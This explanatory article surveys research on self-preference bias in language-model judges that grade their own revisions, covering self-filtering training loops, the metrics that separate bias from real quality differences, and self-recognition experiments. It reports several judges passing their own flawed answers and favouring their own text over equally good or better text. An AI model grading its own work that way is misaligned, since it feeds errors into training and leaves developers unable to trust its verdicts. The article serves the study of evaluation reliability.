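# Self-preference bias when one language model revises and judges its own text

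## How a model comes to judge its own revisions

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing from other sources. Developers now use language models to grade text as well as write it, because human graders are slow and cost money. Biased grades are a bigger problem in training than on a leaderboard. When one model writes an answer, rewrites it, grades the rewrite and then trains on whatever passed, its grading errors carry over into the next version of the model.

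A model acts as the generator when it writes or revises an answer, and as the judge when it scores, compares or accepts answers. The same model can fill both roles. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a study of how models grade news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) point out that such a model receives different prompts in each role and can behave differently.

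### One pass through the loop

Suppose a traveller prompts a model to work out whether she will catch the last bus. She tells it that her flight lands at 14:50, passport control takes about 40 minutes, the walk to the stop takes 25, and the bus leaves at 16:00. The model first answers that she has plenty of time. In response to a second instruction, it critiques this answer for showing no working and giving no margin. In response to a third, it revises the answer to address the critique. It now writes that 40 plus 25 is 55 minutes, so she will reach the stop at 15:45 with 15 minutes to spare.

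The revision fixes every problem the critique raised, but it is still wrong. The sum is 65 minutes, she gets to the stop at 15:55, and one slow queue will make her miss the bus.

Next, following a grading instruction, the model reads the prompt and the revision and gives the revision 9 out of 10, which is above the developer's pass mark of 7. The last step is fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples. The developer adds the prompt and the approved revision to that set, leaving out the first answer and the critique. Training then makes the model more likely to produce this sort of answer straight away. The model learns to show its working, and possibly to repeat the bad sum as well. Keeping only the revisions that the model both wrote and approved is called self-filtering.

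### Where the loop comes from

Few published methods include all these steps. The best-known ones leave out either the verdict or the revision.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) separated three abilities that a model combines when it revises and judges its own text: producing an answer, recognizing that an answer is poor, and explaining the flaw so that a person can understand it. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. The small models in that study were bad at refining answers.

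*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the critique-and-revision sequence widely known. The team started with a model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first reply named an app that would do it. They then told the model to list what was harmful in that reply, and it wrote a critique about privacy and the law. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against the idea. Each critique and revision followed a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The team sampled four critique-revision pairs for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

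No judge selected the good revisions for training. The method section describes training on revisions from all the steps, while the paper's overview mentions only the final ones, and neither describes a filter. A preference model, which is a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score answers, gave the revisions harmlessness scores that rose with each round, but the team used these scores only to measure the revisions, not to discard any. Without a filter, poor revisions can enter the training data. In one published sample, four rounds into a question about shoplifting, the critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the revision dropped the point that theft is illegal. Bai and colleagues report that the critiques were often inaccurate, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm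 anyway. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) still uses much the same sequence of answer, critique, revision and fine-tuning.

In the second stage of *Constitutional AI*, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to a prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one. The feedback model was typically a plain pretrained model, but the team used the original helpful model when they wanted written reasoning before the choice. The judge was therefore a separate model from the generator, and it compared new answers rather than revisions.

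Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) dropped the training in *Self-Refine*. One model answers, writes feedback on its answer and rewrites it, for at most four rounds, and the user normally gets the last version. The model comes closest to giving a verdict when it writes that nothing needs changing, which ends the process. The method raised GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its accuracy on maths problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work that showed successful self-correction from prompted feedback on general tasks, though correction worked well where reliable feedback came from outside the model.

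In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) train a model on its own judgments, without a revision step. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, writes four candidate answers to a prompt and scores each from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers become a training pair, unless their scores tie. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The newly trained model writes and judges in the next round. *What Is Missing* (2026) calls this a moving judge, as opposed to a fixed judge, which is a frozen earlier copy of the model. Meta-Rewarding, a successor described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adds a third role in which the model grades its own grading.

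Yuan and colleagues also tried something closer to the bus example, adding only the approved answers to the training data, and it did not help. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports a similar result with images. One model critiqued, revised and accepted its own images, but the fine-tuning recipes the team tried on the accepted images did not improve the model's output.

In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had one model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, carry out the whole loop. For three rounds, it answered questions, wrote feedback, revised its answers, filtered the revisions by its own feedback and trained on those that passed. Vicuna had learned to give feedback from examples written by GPT-4, so its standards as a judge came partly from a stronger model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the filter in the round they analysed cut about 4,000 training items to 1,800 and raised the share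 of correct ones from 29.89% to 44.10%, so more than half of the items the model approved were still wrong. After training on the filtered set, the model solved 27.67% of the test problems, against 26.90% after training on the unfiltered set.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes a version of the loop in use in September 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 drafted, rewrote and scored some 18,000 documents that illustrate Anthropic's written constitution for its models. After reading a pilot sample by hand, Lowet and Kurzeja set the pass marks for advice dialogues at 9 out of 10 for agreement with the constitution and 8 out of 10 for realism. Out of 4,000 advice scenarios, 1,960 became training records. Lowet and Kurzeja attribute most of the losses to refusals at the drafting stage, filters on named AI products and personas, and caps on stock phrases, rather than to the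 strict pass marks. A third of the system prompts had opened with the same label, which a fixed rule dealt with rather than the scorer. The approved text was then used to train smaller models, not Opus 5 itself, so any mistake that Opus 5 overlooked would be passed on to them.

### Two kinds of verdict, and how to check them

A model can judge by scoring one answer or choosing between two. Scores need a pass mark, and they depend heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. Yuan and colleagues used a prompt that adds a point for each of five qualities, including relevance and clarity. With it, their starting model ranked pairs of answers the same way human raters did 65.1% of the time. With a prompt that described the five points as a multiple-choice scale of quality, the figure was 26.6%. A score can also come from the model's own probabilities instead of a written grade. *Why Self-Rewarding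 Works* (2026) defines the reward for an answer as the log-probability the model assigns to it, so the model rates highest whatever it was most likely to write.

A model can judge a revision by choosing between it and the answer it replaces, which avoids the need for a pass mark. But the model still picks one when both are wrong, so its choice shows at most that the revision is an improvement. The choice can also depend on the order of the answers. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the positions of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

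Checking whether a verdict was right requires a gold label, which is a verdict on quality from outside the judge, such as a human rating, a known answer or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code does its job). For the bus question, the gold label comes from adding 40 and 25 correctly. When gold labels are plentiful, they can replace the model's own approval. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model writes an answer and a critique of it, and the two enter the training set only if the critique's assessment matches the ground truth. Self-filtering is for cases where there are too few gold labels to do this, and a small labelled sample is then needed to measure how good the judge is.

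Here are ten invented revisions, half of them good, with a pass mark of 7. Revision 6 is the bus answer.

| Revision | Gold label | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 9 | accept |
| 2 | good | 9 | accept |
| 3 | good | 8 | accept |
| 4 | good | 7 | accept |
| 5 | good | 5 | reject |
| 6 | flawed | 9 | accept |
| 7 | flawed | 8 | accept |
| 8 | flawed | 7 | accept |
| 9 | flawed | 6 | reject |
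| 10 | flawed | 3 | reject |

The true acceptance rate is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, here four out of five, or 80%. The false acceptance rate, which papers often call the false-positive rate, is the share of flawed answers that it accepts, here three out of five, or 60%. Both rates matter, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true acceptance rate but filters nothing. Raising the pass mark to 9 lowers the false acceptance rate to 20%, but it also halves the true acceptance rate to 40%, and the judge still accepts the bus answer. For comparison, the rounded counts that Lu and colleagues report for their maths filter give a true acceptance rate of about 66% and a false acceptance rate of about 36%.

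### Why a flawed revision gets through

The table records that the judge accepted the bus answer, but not why. There are four things to keep apart here.

General leniency is a readiness to accept flawed text whoever wrote it. A lenient judge accepts the bus answer because it reads well and contains a sum, and would accept it from another writer too. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback on maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, while its first answers were right only 74.8% of the time. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. Because it was checking only its own answers, general leniency is just one of the possible explanations.

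A model shows self-preference when it scores its own text higher than someone else's text of equal quality. A self-preferring judge passes the bus answer because it gives that answer a point or two more than it would give the same answer from another source. Equal quality is hard to establish, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews work showing that raw score differences can mix bias with real differences in quality. Harmful self-preference occurs when a model favours its own answer even though a gold label marks it as the worse one. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested six model families and found that self-bias was prevalent when models refined or rewarded their own text.

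Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. It does not imply self-awareness, and Panickssery and colleagues stress that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. Recognition affects a score only if the judge marks text more leniently after identifying it as its own.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two models, or two roles of one model, share more often than they would if their errors were independent. The judge accepts the bus answer because it redoes the sum and gets 55 again. Such a judge may be strict about everything else and have no preference for its own text. The problem can also remain when a different model does the judging. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses models from different vendors for its checks, on the grounds that models of the same family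 share biases and their agreement is weak evidence.

If the judge accepts fewer flawed answers from another model than from itself, leniency alone cannot explain the difference. This comparison does not separate self-preference from correlated errors, however, since the other model's answers will contain different mistakes, perhaps ones that this judge happens to catch. A fairer test keeps the mistake and changes the author, for instance by having another model write out the bus answer in its own words with the 55 left in. If the judge still accepts the answer, it probably has a problem with the sum or is too lenient in general. If it now rejects the answer, the original wording or authorship probably influenced its earlier judgment.

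## How self-preference is measured and how large it is

One recent test of a judge keeps the mistake the same and changes the author. Earlier, simpler tests had a model choose between its own text and someone else's, and checked whether it chose its own text more often than people chose it. Studies disagree about how large self-preference is mostly because they compare the model's choices with different baselines.

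### News summaries in 2024

Panickssery and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include a human-written summary of each article. Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarized the articles. The researchers matched the punctuation and opening capitals of the machine summaries to the human ones, which removed one obvious clue to the author. Each model judged its own summaries against those of the other two models and the human writers. The prompt did not name the other source.

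In the pairwise version, the model reads two summaries and picks the better one. The team took the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible replies, scaled them to add up to 1, repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged the two results. If a judge gives its own summary a probability of 0.8 when that summary comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its self-preference score for that pair is 0.7. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

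Swapping the order corrects for position, but it can also make a bad judge look fair. A judge that always picks the first option scores 0.5, the same as a judge with no preference. This matters for Llama 2, which reversed most of its choices when the order changed, and to some extent for GPT-3.5, which reversed 58% of them. When the team counted only the pairs where the choice stayed the same, the models still favoured their own outputs.

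In the individual version, the model sees one summary and rates it from 1 to 5. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a judge that gives a 4 probability 0.7 and a 5 probability 0.3 has a rating of 4.3. To compare this with the pairwise scores, they divided the judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for both. If it rates its own summary 4.3 and the other 3.7, the score is 0.54. This scale compresses differences, so even a 5 against a 1 gives only 0.83.

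GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries most strongly when compared against human summaries. In the individual ratings, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed signs of self-preference, while Llama 2 rated summaries from every source about the same.

A model might prefer its own summaries because they are better, so Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 English-speaking humanities graduates in the United States to compare the models' summaries, collecting 300 judgments for each pair of models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 57% of these judgments and Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 beat Llama 2 in 58%. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries far more strongly than the human judges did. The researchers concluded that the models' self-preference was out of proportion to the differences in quality.

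That conclusion is plausible, but disagreement among human raters pulls their win rate towards 50%, which can make an accurate judge look biased by comparison. Suppose GPT-4's summary were slightly better every time. Human raters who only sometimes notice the difference might pick it 57% of the time, while a judge that always noticed it would correctly pick it 100% of the time. The result may also depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues found more self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 with summaries, but they point out that Koo and colleagues (2023) found the reverse with question answering.

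### When the judge really is the better writer

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. If its answers are better in 90% of comparisons and it picks them 90% of the time, it has no bias, yet its raw self-preference score would be among the highest. With news summaries, it is hard to distinguish bias from accurate judgment because nobody can look up which summary is correct.

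Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs checked by tests (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, so no judge faced easier opponents than another. Judges could declare a tie. They saw each pair in both orders, and the team counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

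The better a model was at a task, the more it preferred its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. Better models were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On maths problems that only one of the two models got right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. On this evidence, most self-preference in strong models is justified.

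Qwen2.5-72B did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. It still preferred its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on MMLU. The team used this rate to measure harmful self-preference. The rate tended to rise with a model's ability, although the link was weaker for code.

Both results can hold because one is a share of the judge's votes for itself and the other is a share of its wrong answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 problems that only one of them solved, and its own answer is correct in 95. It picks itself in 92 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Of its 96 votes for itself, 92 are right, or about 96%, but it also picked 4 of its 5 wrong answers, or 80%. These errors would barely affect a leaderboard because the judge is nearly always right, but a filter meant to catch the five wrong answers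 would catch only one.

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, vote on which answer was better, and used their combined verdict as the gold label. The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three gold judges give them.

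The reasoning behind the score goes as follows. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and the other one, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own text. The team assumes that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of

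σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

over all the prompts. With a quality gap of 1 and a bias of 0.5, a fair judge picks the answer 73% of the time and the biased judge 82%, for a DBG score of about 9 points. With a quality gap of 3, the same bias moves the figure only from 95% to 97%. The score therefore removes most of the effect of quality but not all of it. A judge paired with a much weaker or much stronger model will look fairer than the same judge in a close contest.

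Without the gold verdict, a model can appear to favor its own answers when it doesn't. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Under the older method, this difference would count as self-preference. But the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

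The gold judges are also language models and have their own biases. When the team compared them with human annotators on 100 instructions, the overall win rates were close, at 66% from the gold judges and 63% from the annotators, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. The score is therefore more reliable for averages than for deciding whether a particular verdict was wrong.

The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Using the DBG score, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models are fairer. Measured against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1%. Training also mattered. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6% and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.2%. Chen, Wei and colleagues, however, found that stronger models defend their mistakes more. Both findings can be right if the bias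 is split into its parts.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from the overall gap between how often a judge votes for itself and how often it deserves to win. Call the share of comparisons it deserves to win a. In those comparisons it votes for itself with average probability r, and in the ones it deserves to lose, with average probability w. Its overall vote for itself is then

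a·r + (1 − a)·w

The bias is this figure minus a. Since a·r − a equals −a·(1 − r), the result is

bias = (1 − a)·w − a·(1 − r)

The first term, unearned credit, is the model's votes for its own answers when they were worse. The second, unrecognized merit, is the votes it withheld from its own answers when they were better.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it with probability 0.9 when it is better and 0.5 when it is worse. The judge then votes for itself with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so its bias is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. The same bias can be split into unearned credit, when the judge votes for its own worse answer (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20), and unrecognized merit, when it votes against its own better answer (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). Subtracting the second from the first again gives 0.14.

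The subtraction is a problem because the two kinds of error cancel. If the judge voted for its own good answers with probability 0.67 instead of 0.9, the unrecognized merit would rise to 0.20 and the measured bias would vanish, even though the judge would still vote for half of its bad answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on w, how often the judge votes for its own worse answers, which is close to what Chen, Wei and colleagues call harmful self-preference.

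Overall bias depends partly on how often a model deserves to win, which may help explain the disagreement about size. A tiny model that deserves to win 8% of the time and votes at random has unearned credit of 0.46 and unrecognized merit of 0.04, for a bias of 0.42. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about that. A strong model that deserves to win 95% of the time, and votes for 97% of its good answers and 86% of its bad ones, has a bias of only about 0.015. Its overall bias is much lower even though it votes for a larger share of its own bad answers (86% versus 50%). The DBG score measures this kind of overall bias.

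A judge can also get a large bias score without favouring any writer, as the tiny model does. It votes at random, and its score is large simply because it is both a poor writer and a poor judge.

### Showing the judge someone else's mistake

A model that cannot solve a problem will probably also struggle to judge answers to it. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer, it has already failed to solve the problem, so in some of these cases it would have preferred a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

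Roytburg and colleagues added a control for this. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, and find another model whose answer also lost to that reference. The judge then compares the other model's answer with the reference. Neither answer is its own, so it cannot be favouring itself. They compare this vote with the judge's vote when its own answer is set against the same reference. Averaged over many questions, the difference measures how much more the judge favours an answer because it wrote it.

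Suppose the judge in the earlier example votes for its own worse answers with probability 0.50 and for other models' equally bad answers with probability 0.45. The excess is 0.05, so only 0.02 of the judge's 0.20 in unearned credit depends on who wrote the answer.

The team applied the control to setups from four earlier studies, including both studies led by researchers named Chen and the 2024 summaries. In the selected results below, the third column gives the judge's average vote for its own worse answers, and the last column gives what remains after subtracting the control.

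| Judge | Test | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
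| Qwen2.5-32B | MBPP+ | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The tiny Qwen model had the largest DBG score in its series but has no measurable preference for itself, because it votes for a losing answer about half the time, whoever wrote it. Qwen2.5-32B votes for its own losing answers much less often, but more than half of those votes occur only because it wrote the answer. Self-preference can also vary by task within one model, since Llama-3.3-70B shows a large amount on knowledge questions and none on maths.

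The paper describes its main figures inconsistently. According to the abstract, 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant, "covering" 89.6% of the self-preference. According to the introduction, the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference, 44% of experiments should show no bias or negative bias, and 50% lose statistical significance.

The full results cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset, and they show what each figure counts. The excess is still significant at the 5% level in 28 combinations (52%) and not significant in 26 (48%). These must be the 51% and the 50%, so those figures count combinations, not individual examples. Without the four combinations that use news summaries, 22 of 50 lose significance, which is 44%. The excess is zero or negative in only 17 of those 50, so the 44% counts results that are not significant. The 89.6% is the average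 share of the excess that the control removes across the same 50 combinations.

Averaging the percentage drops exaggerates the overall drop a little, because a judge that prefers other models' mistakes to its own counts as a drop of more than 100%. Plain averages of the same 50 results are easier to interpret. The judges voted for their own worse answers about 39% of the time, about 5 percentage points more than the control. This excess is small on average but real. If no judge favoured itself, chance would produce about three significant results out of 54, but 28 were significant.

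The control depends on a fair match, but two answers that both lost to the reference may not be equally bad, and on open-ended tasks nobody can check how bad each one is. The negative results for summaries call for particular caution because GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which might have lost to the reference more narrowly. GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, and the GPT-4 results rest on 59 and 104 lost comparisons. These results weaken the 2024 finding but do not prove that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries.

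Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching for the other tasks in several ways. The estimates changed little when they left out models from the judge's own family. They also changed little when they kept only the answers that repeated the judge's own wrong answer, although they became less precise. This last check is close to the bus test, in which a different author gives the same answer of 55 minutes.

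The starting figure also varies between studies. Roytburg and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong maths answers at 54.1%, while Chen, Wei and colleagues reported 86%. The lower figure averages the probabilities behind the votes, and the higher one counts final verdicts, which pushes a mild preference up towards 100%. Neither number is precise, and the lower one is based on only 20 wrong answers.

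A self-judging filter is still not safe. The control separates favouritism from general weakness as a judge, but a flawed answer that passes for either reason ends up in the training data. If the 39% carried over to a filter, replacing the judge with one of similar skill but without the favouritism would, on average, lower it only to about 34%.

### Judges that check written criteria

Developers increasingly give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "The answer contains no commas", and have it mark each one as met or not met. Such narrow criteria should leave less room for favouritism.

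Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference in 12 judge models, all released in 2025, on three sets of tasks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, of which the team used 177, with 5,685 tests. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 criteria, many of which are matters of opinion, such as tone.

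One measure of self-preference divides a judge's false acceptance rate on its own text by its rate on text from models outside its family. A false acceptance occurs when the judge passes a criterion that the text fails. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with both. The ratio estimates own-error dependence, which is a judge's greater tendency to accept a flawed answer because the same model produced it. Because the ratio does not match answers question by question, it can also reflect differences in the mistakes themselves.

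On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it, at 1.30 for Qwen3-235B and 1.08 for Gemma-3-27B. Results varied more on the other two tests. The last column shows how far each judge raised or lowered its own overall HealthBench score, on a 100-point scale, compared with a reference panel after adjusting for the judge's general leniency.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio | Shift in own HealthBench score |
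|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 | 1.03 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.03 | 1.10 | −1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 0.96 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.06 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 | +1.0 |
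| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 ratios are clearly above 1 and none is clearly below. On HealthBench, six are clearly above 1 and four are clearly below, so those four judges were stricter with themselves than with others. The largest ratios come from code, so criteria that a program can check do not protect against self-preference.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 does not show how many failing programs it accepted, because a rise in the false acceptance rate from 0.1% to 2% gives the same ratio as a rise from 1% to 20%. GPT-5 still gave the right verdict on 97% of all the tests.

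GPT-5 writes good programs, so the few mistakes it makes may be subtle ones that any judge would miss, which could raise its ratio even without self-preference. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how often all 12 judges got the verdicts right and calculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 for the hardest programs, 15 in the next group, 7 in the one after that and 0 for the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains part of GPT-5's excess, but far from all of it. The evidence is weaker for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio fell from 6 to 1.1 among the hardest programs, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in every group.

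HealthBench has no answer key, so the reference is a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. Each judge evaluates its own answers, and the test includes other models from its family. Pombal and colleagues expect this to hide some self-preference, because each judge's bias influences the majority vote that its own verdicts are compared with.

The shift in a judge's score for itself also needs to be compared with the shifts other judges gave it. Gemma-3-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points, the most of any judge. But both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated it by 3 to 5 points, so perhaps 6 to 8 of its points are favouritism. GPT-5 raised its own score by less, 4.6 points, but this stands out more because most judges from other families underrated it, and the most generous of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, added only 1.9. Five judges lowered their own scores.

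Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and when to refer someone to emergency care than on criteria about following instructions. They also favoured themselves more on negative criteria, which describe faults and deduct points when they apply. With the open-weight judges on IFEval, choosing between two answers produced much more self-preference than checking criteria did. Giving one overall score produced about as much as checking criteria.

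### Human preferences in seven languages

The HealthBench reference is made of models, whereas *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators. They compared 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, and chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

To measure self-preference, the team selected the comparisons that included an answer from the judge's own model or a related one. They then tested whether the judge favoured that answer more than the annotators and a set of control judges did. The control judges matter because models may share tastes that people lack. For example, most judges in the study favoured longer answers more than the annotators did. Without the control, a judge whose own answers are long could seem to favour itself when it only favours length.

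Nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related writer showed self-preference, between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers by the much older GPT-4. The other three pairings fell below this range, and in at least two of them the judge marked the related writer's answers down. Llama-3.3-70B marked down its own answers by 3.2 points. GPT-4o-mini marked down GPT-4's answers by 7.0 points, although it favoured its own by 10.0. Sharing a developer is evidently not enough to make a judge favour a writer, and the same judge can treat two related writers very differently.

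On average the effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). The safety figure may reflect the data more than the judges, because annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, leaving few real winners for a judge to get wrong. Only one person annotated each comparison and a second reviewed the label, so some of the gap between judges and people comes from individual taste.

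### A panel that scores its own members

Published benchmarks now often combine several judges, some from the same families as the models under test. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 prompts to test how models handle early warning signs of harm to children. Three of the seven models tested also serve as the judges, rating each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%. An answer fails if its weighted score is 1.7 or more.

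With these weights, the Claude judge's score nearly always determines whether an answer passes. If it gives a 2 and the other two judges give a 1, the weighted score is 1.4 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7, and the answer fails. If it gives a 1, the answer passes unless GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or gives a 3 and Gemini gives a 5. If the Claude judge tended to give Claude answers a 1 where it gave other answers a 2, Claude answers would therefore usually pass where the others failed.

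Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 2.3% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than most, while GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0%. That ranking alone cannot show favouritism, because the Claude answers may have been safer. Raw self-preference scores have the same limitation, since they don't separate bias from real differences in quality.

The team chose the weights to match human labels as closely as possible, and Opus 4.6 received 70% of the weight because its judgments agreed with people's. On held-out answers, the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other (0.55 against 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). When the panel passed one of two answers to a prompt and failed the other, people preferred the passing answer 89.3% of the time.

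A judge can agree well with human labels overall and still favour Claude answers, because errors on those answers make up only part of the total. Comparing the judge's false acceptance rate on Claude answers with its rate on all other answers, both measured against human labels, tests for this bias.

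## Why a judge favours its own text

Roytburg and colleagues attributed an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better, so the favouritism left to explain is fairly small. There are two main explanations for it. One is self-recognition, in which a judge detects that a text is its own and marks it more leniently. The other is familiarity, in which a judge favours any text it would have been likely to write, and its own text fits that description best.

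Familiarity and self-recognition would have different effects when another model words an answer almost exactly as the judge would have. If familiarity causes the bias, the judge will favour that answer as much as its own, whereas if self-recognition is the cause, it will favour the answer only when it mistakes it for its own work.

### Picking out its own summary

To measure self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues reused their pairs of news summaries but asked each model which summary it had written instead of which was better. GPT-4 answered correctly 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a person, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also beat 50% overall, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's.

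Accuracy fell when the models saw one summary at a time and answered yes or no to whether they had written it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 said yes to nearly every summary, while GPT-4 rarely did. GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.04 for its own summaries, 0.01 for human ones and 0.20 for Llama 2's, so it was more likely to claim Llama 2's summaries than its own. A judge that filters revisions by scoring them one at a time has the same harder task, because it has no second text for comparison.

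### Training a model to recognize itself

Panickssery and colleagues then trained models to recognise their own text, to test whether self-preference would increase. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of 500 articles, with the model's own summary as the correct choice. Both models passed 90% accuracy on new articles. Their self-preference rose roughly linearly with their recognition scores, and the effects of training on one news collection carried over to the other.

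Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so the team also trained the two models on tasks unrelated to authorship. These covered length, vowel counts and readability, and two further versions learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The resulting models also showed about as much self-preference as their recognition scores predicted. The team then checked whether fine-tuning had made the models better writers. Excluding runs that damaged a model's writing, judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, so better writing does not explain the result.

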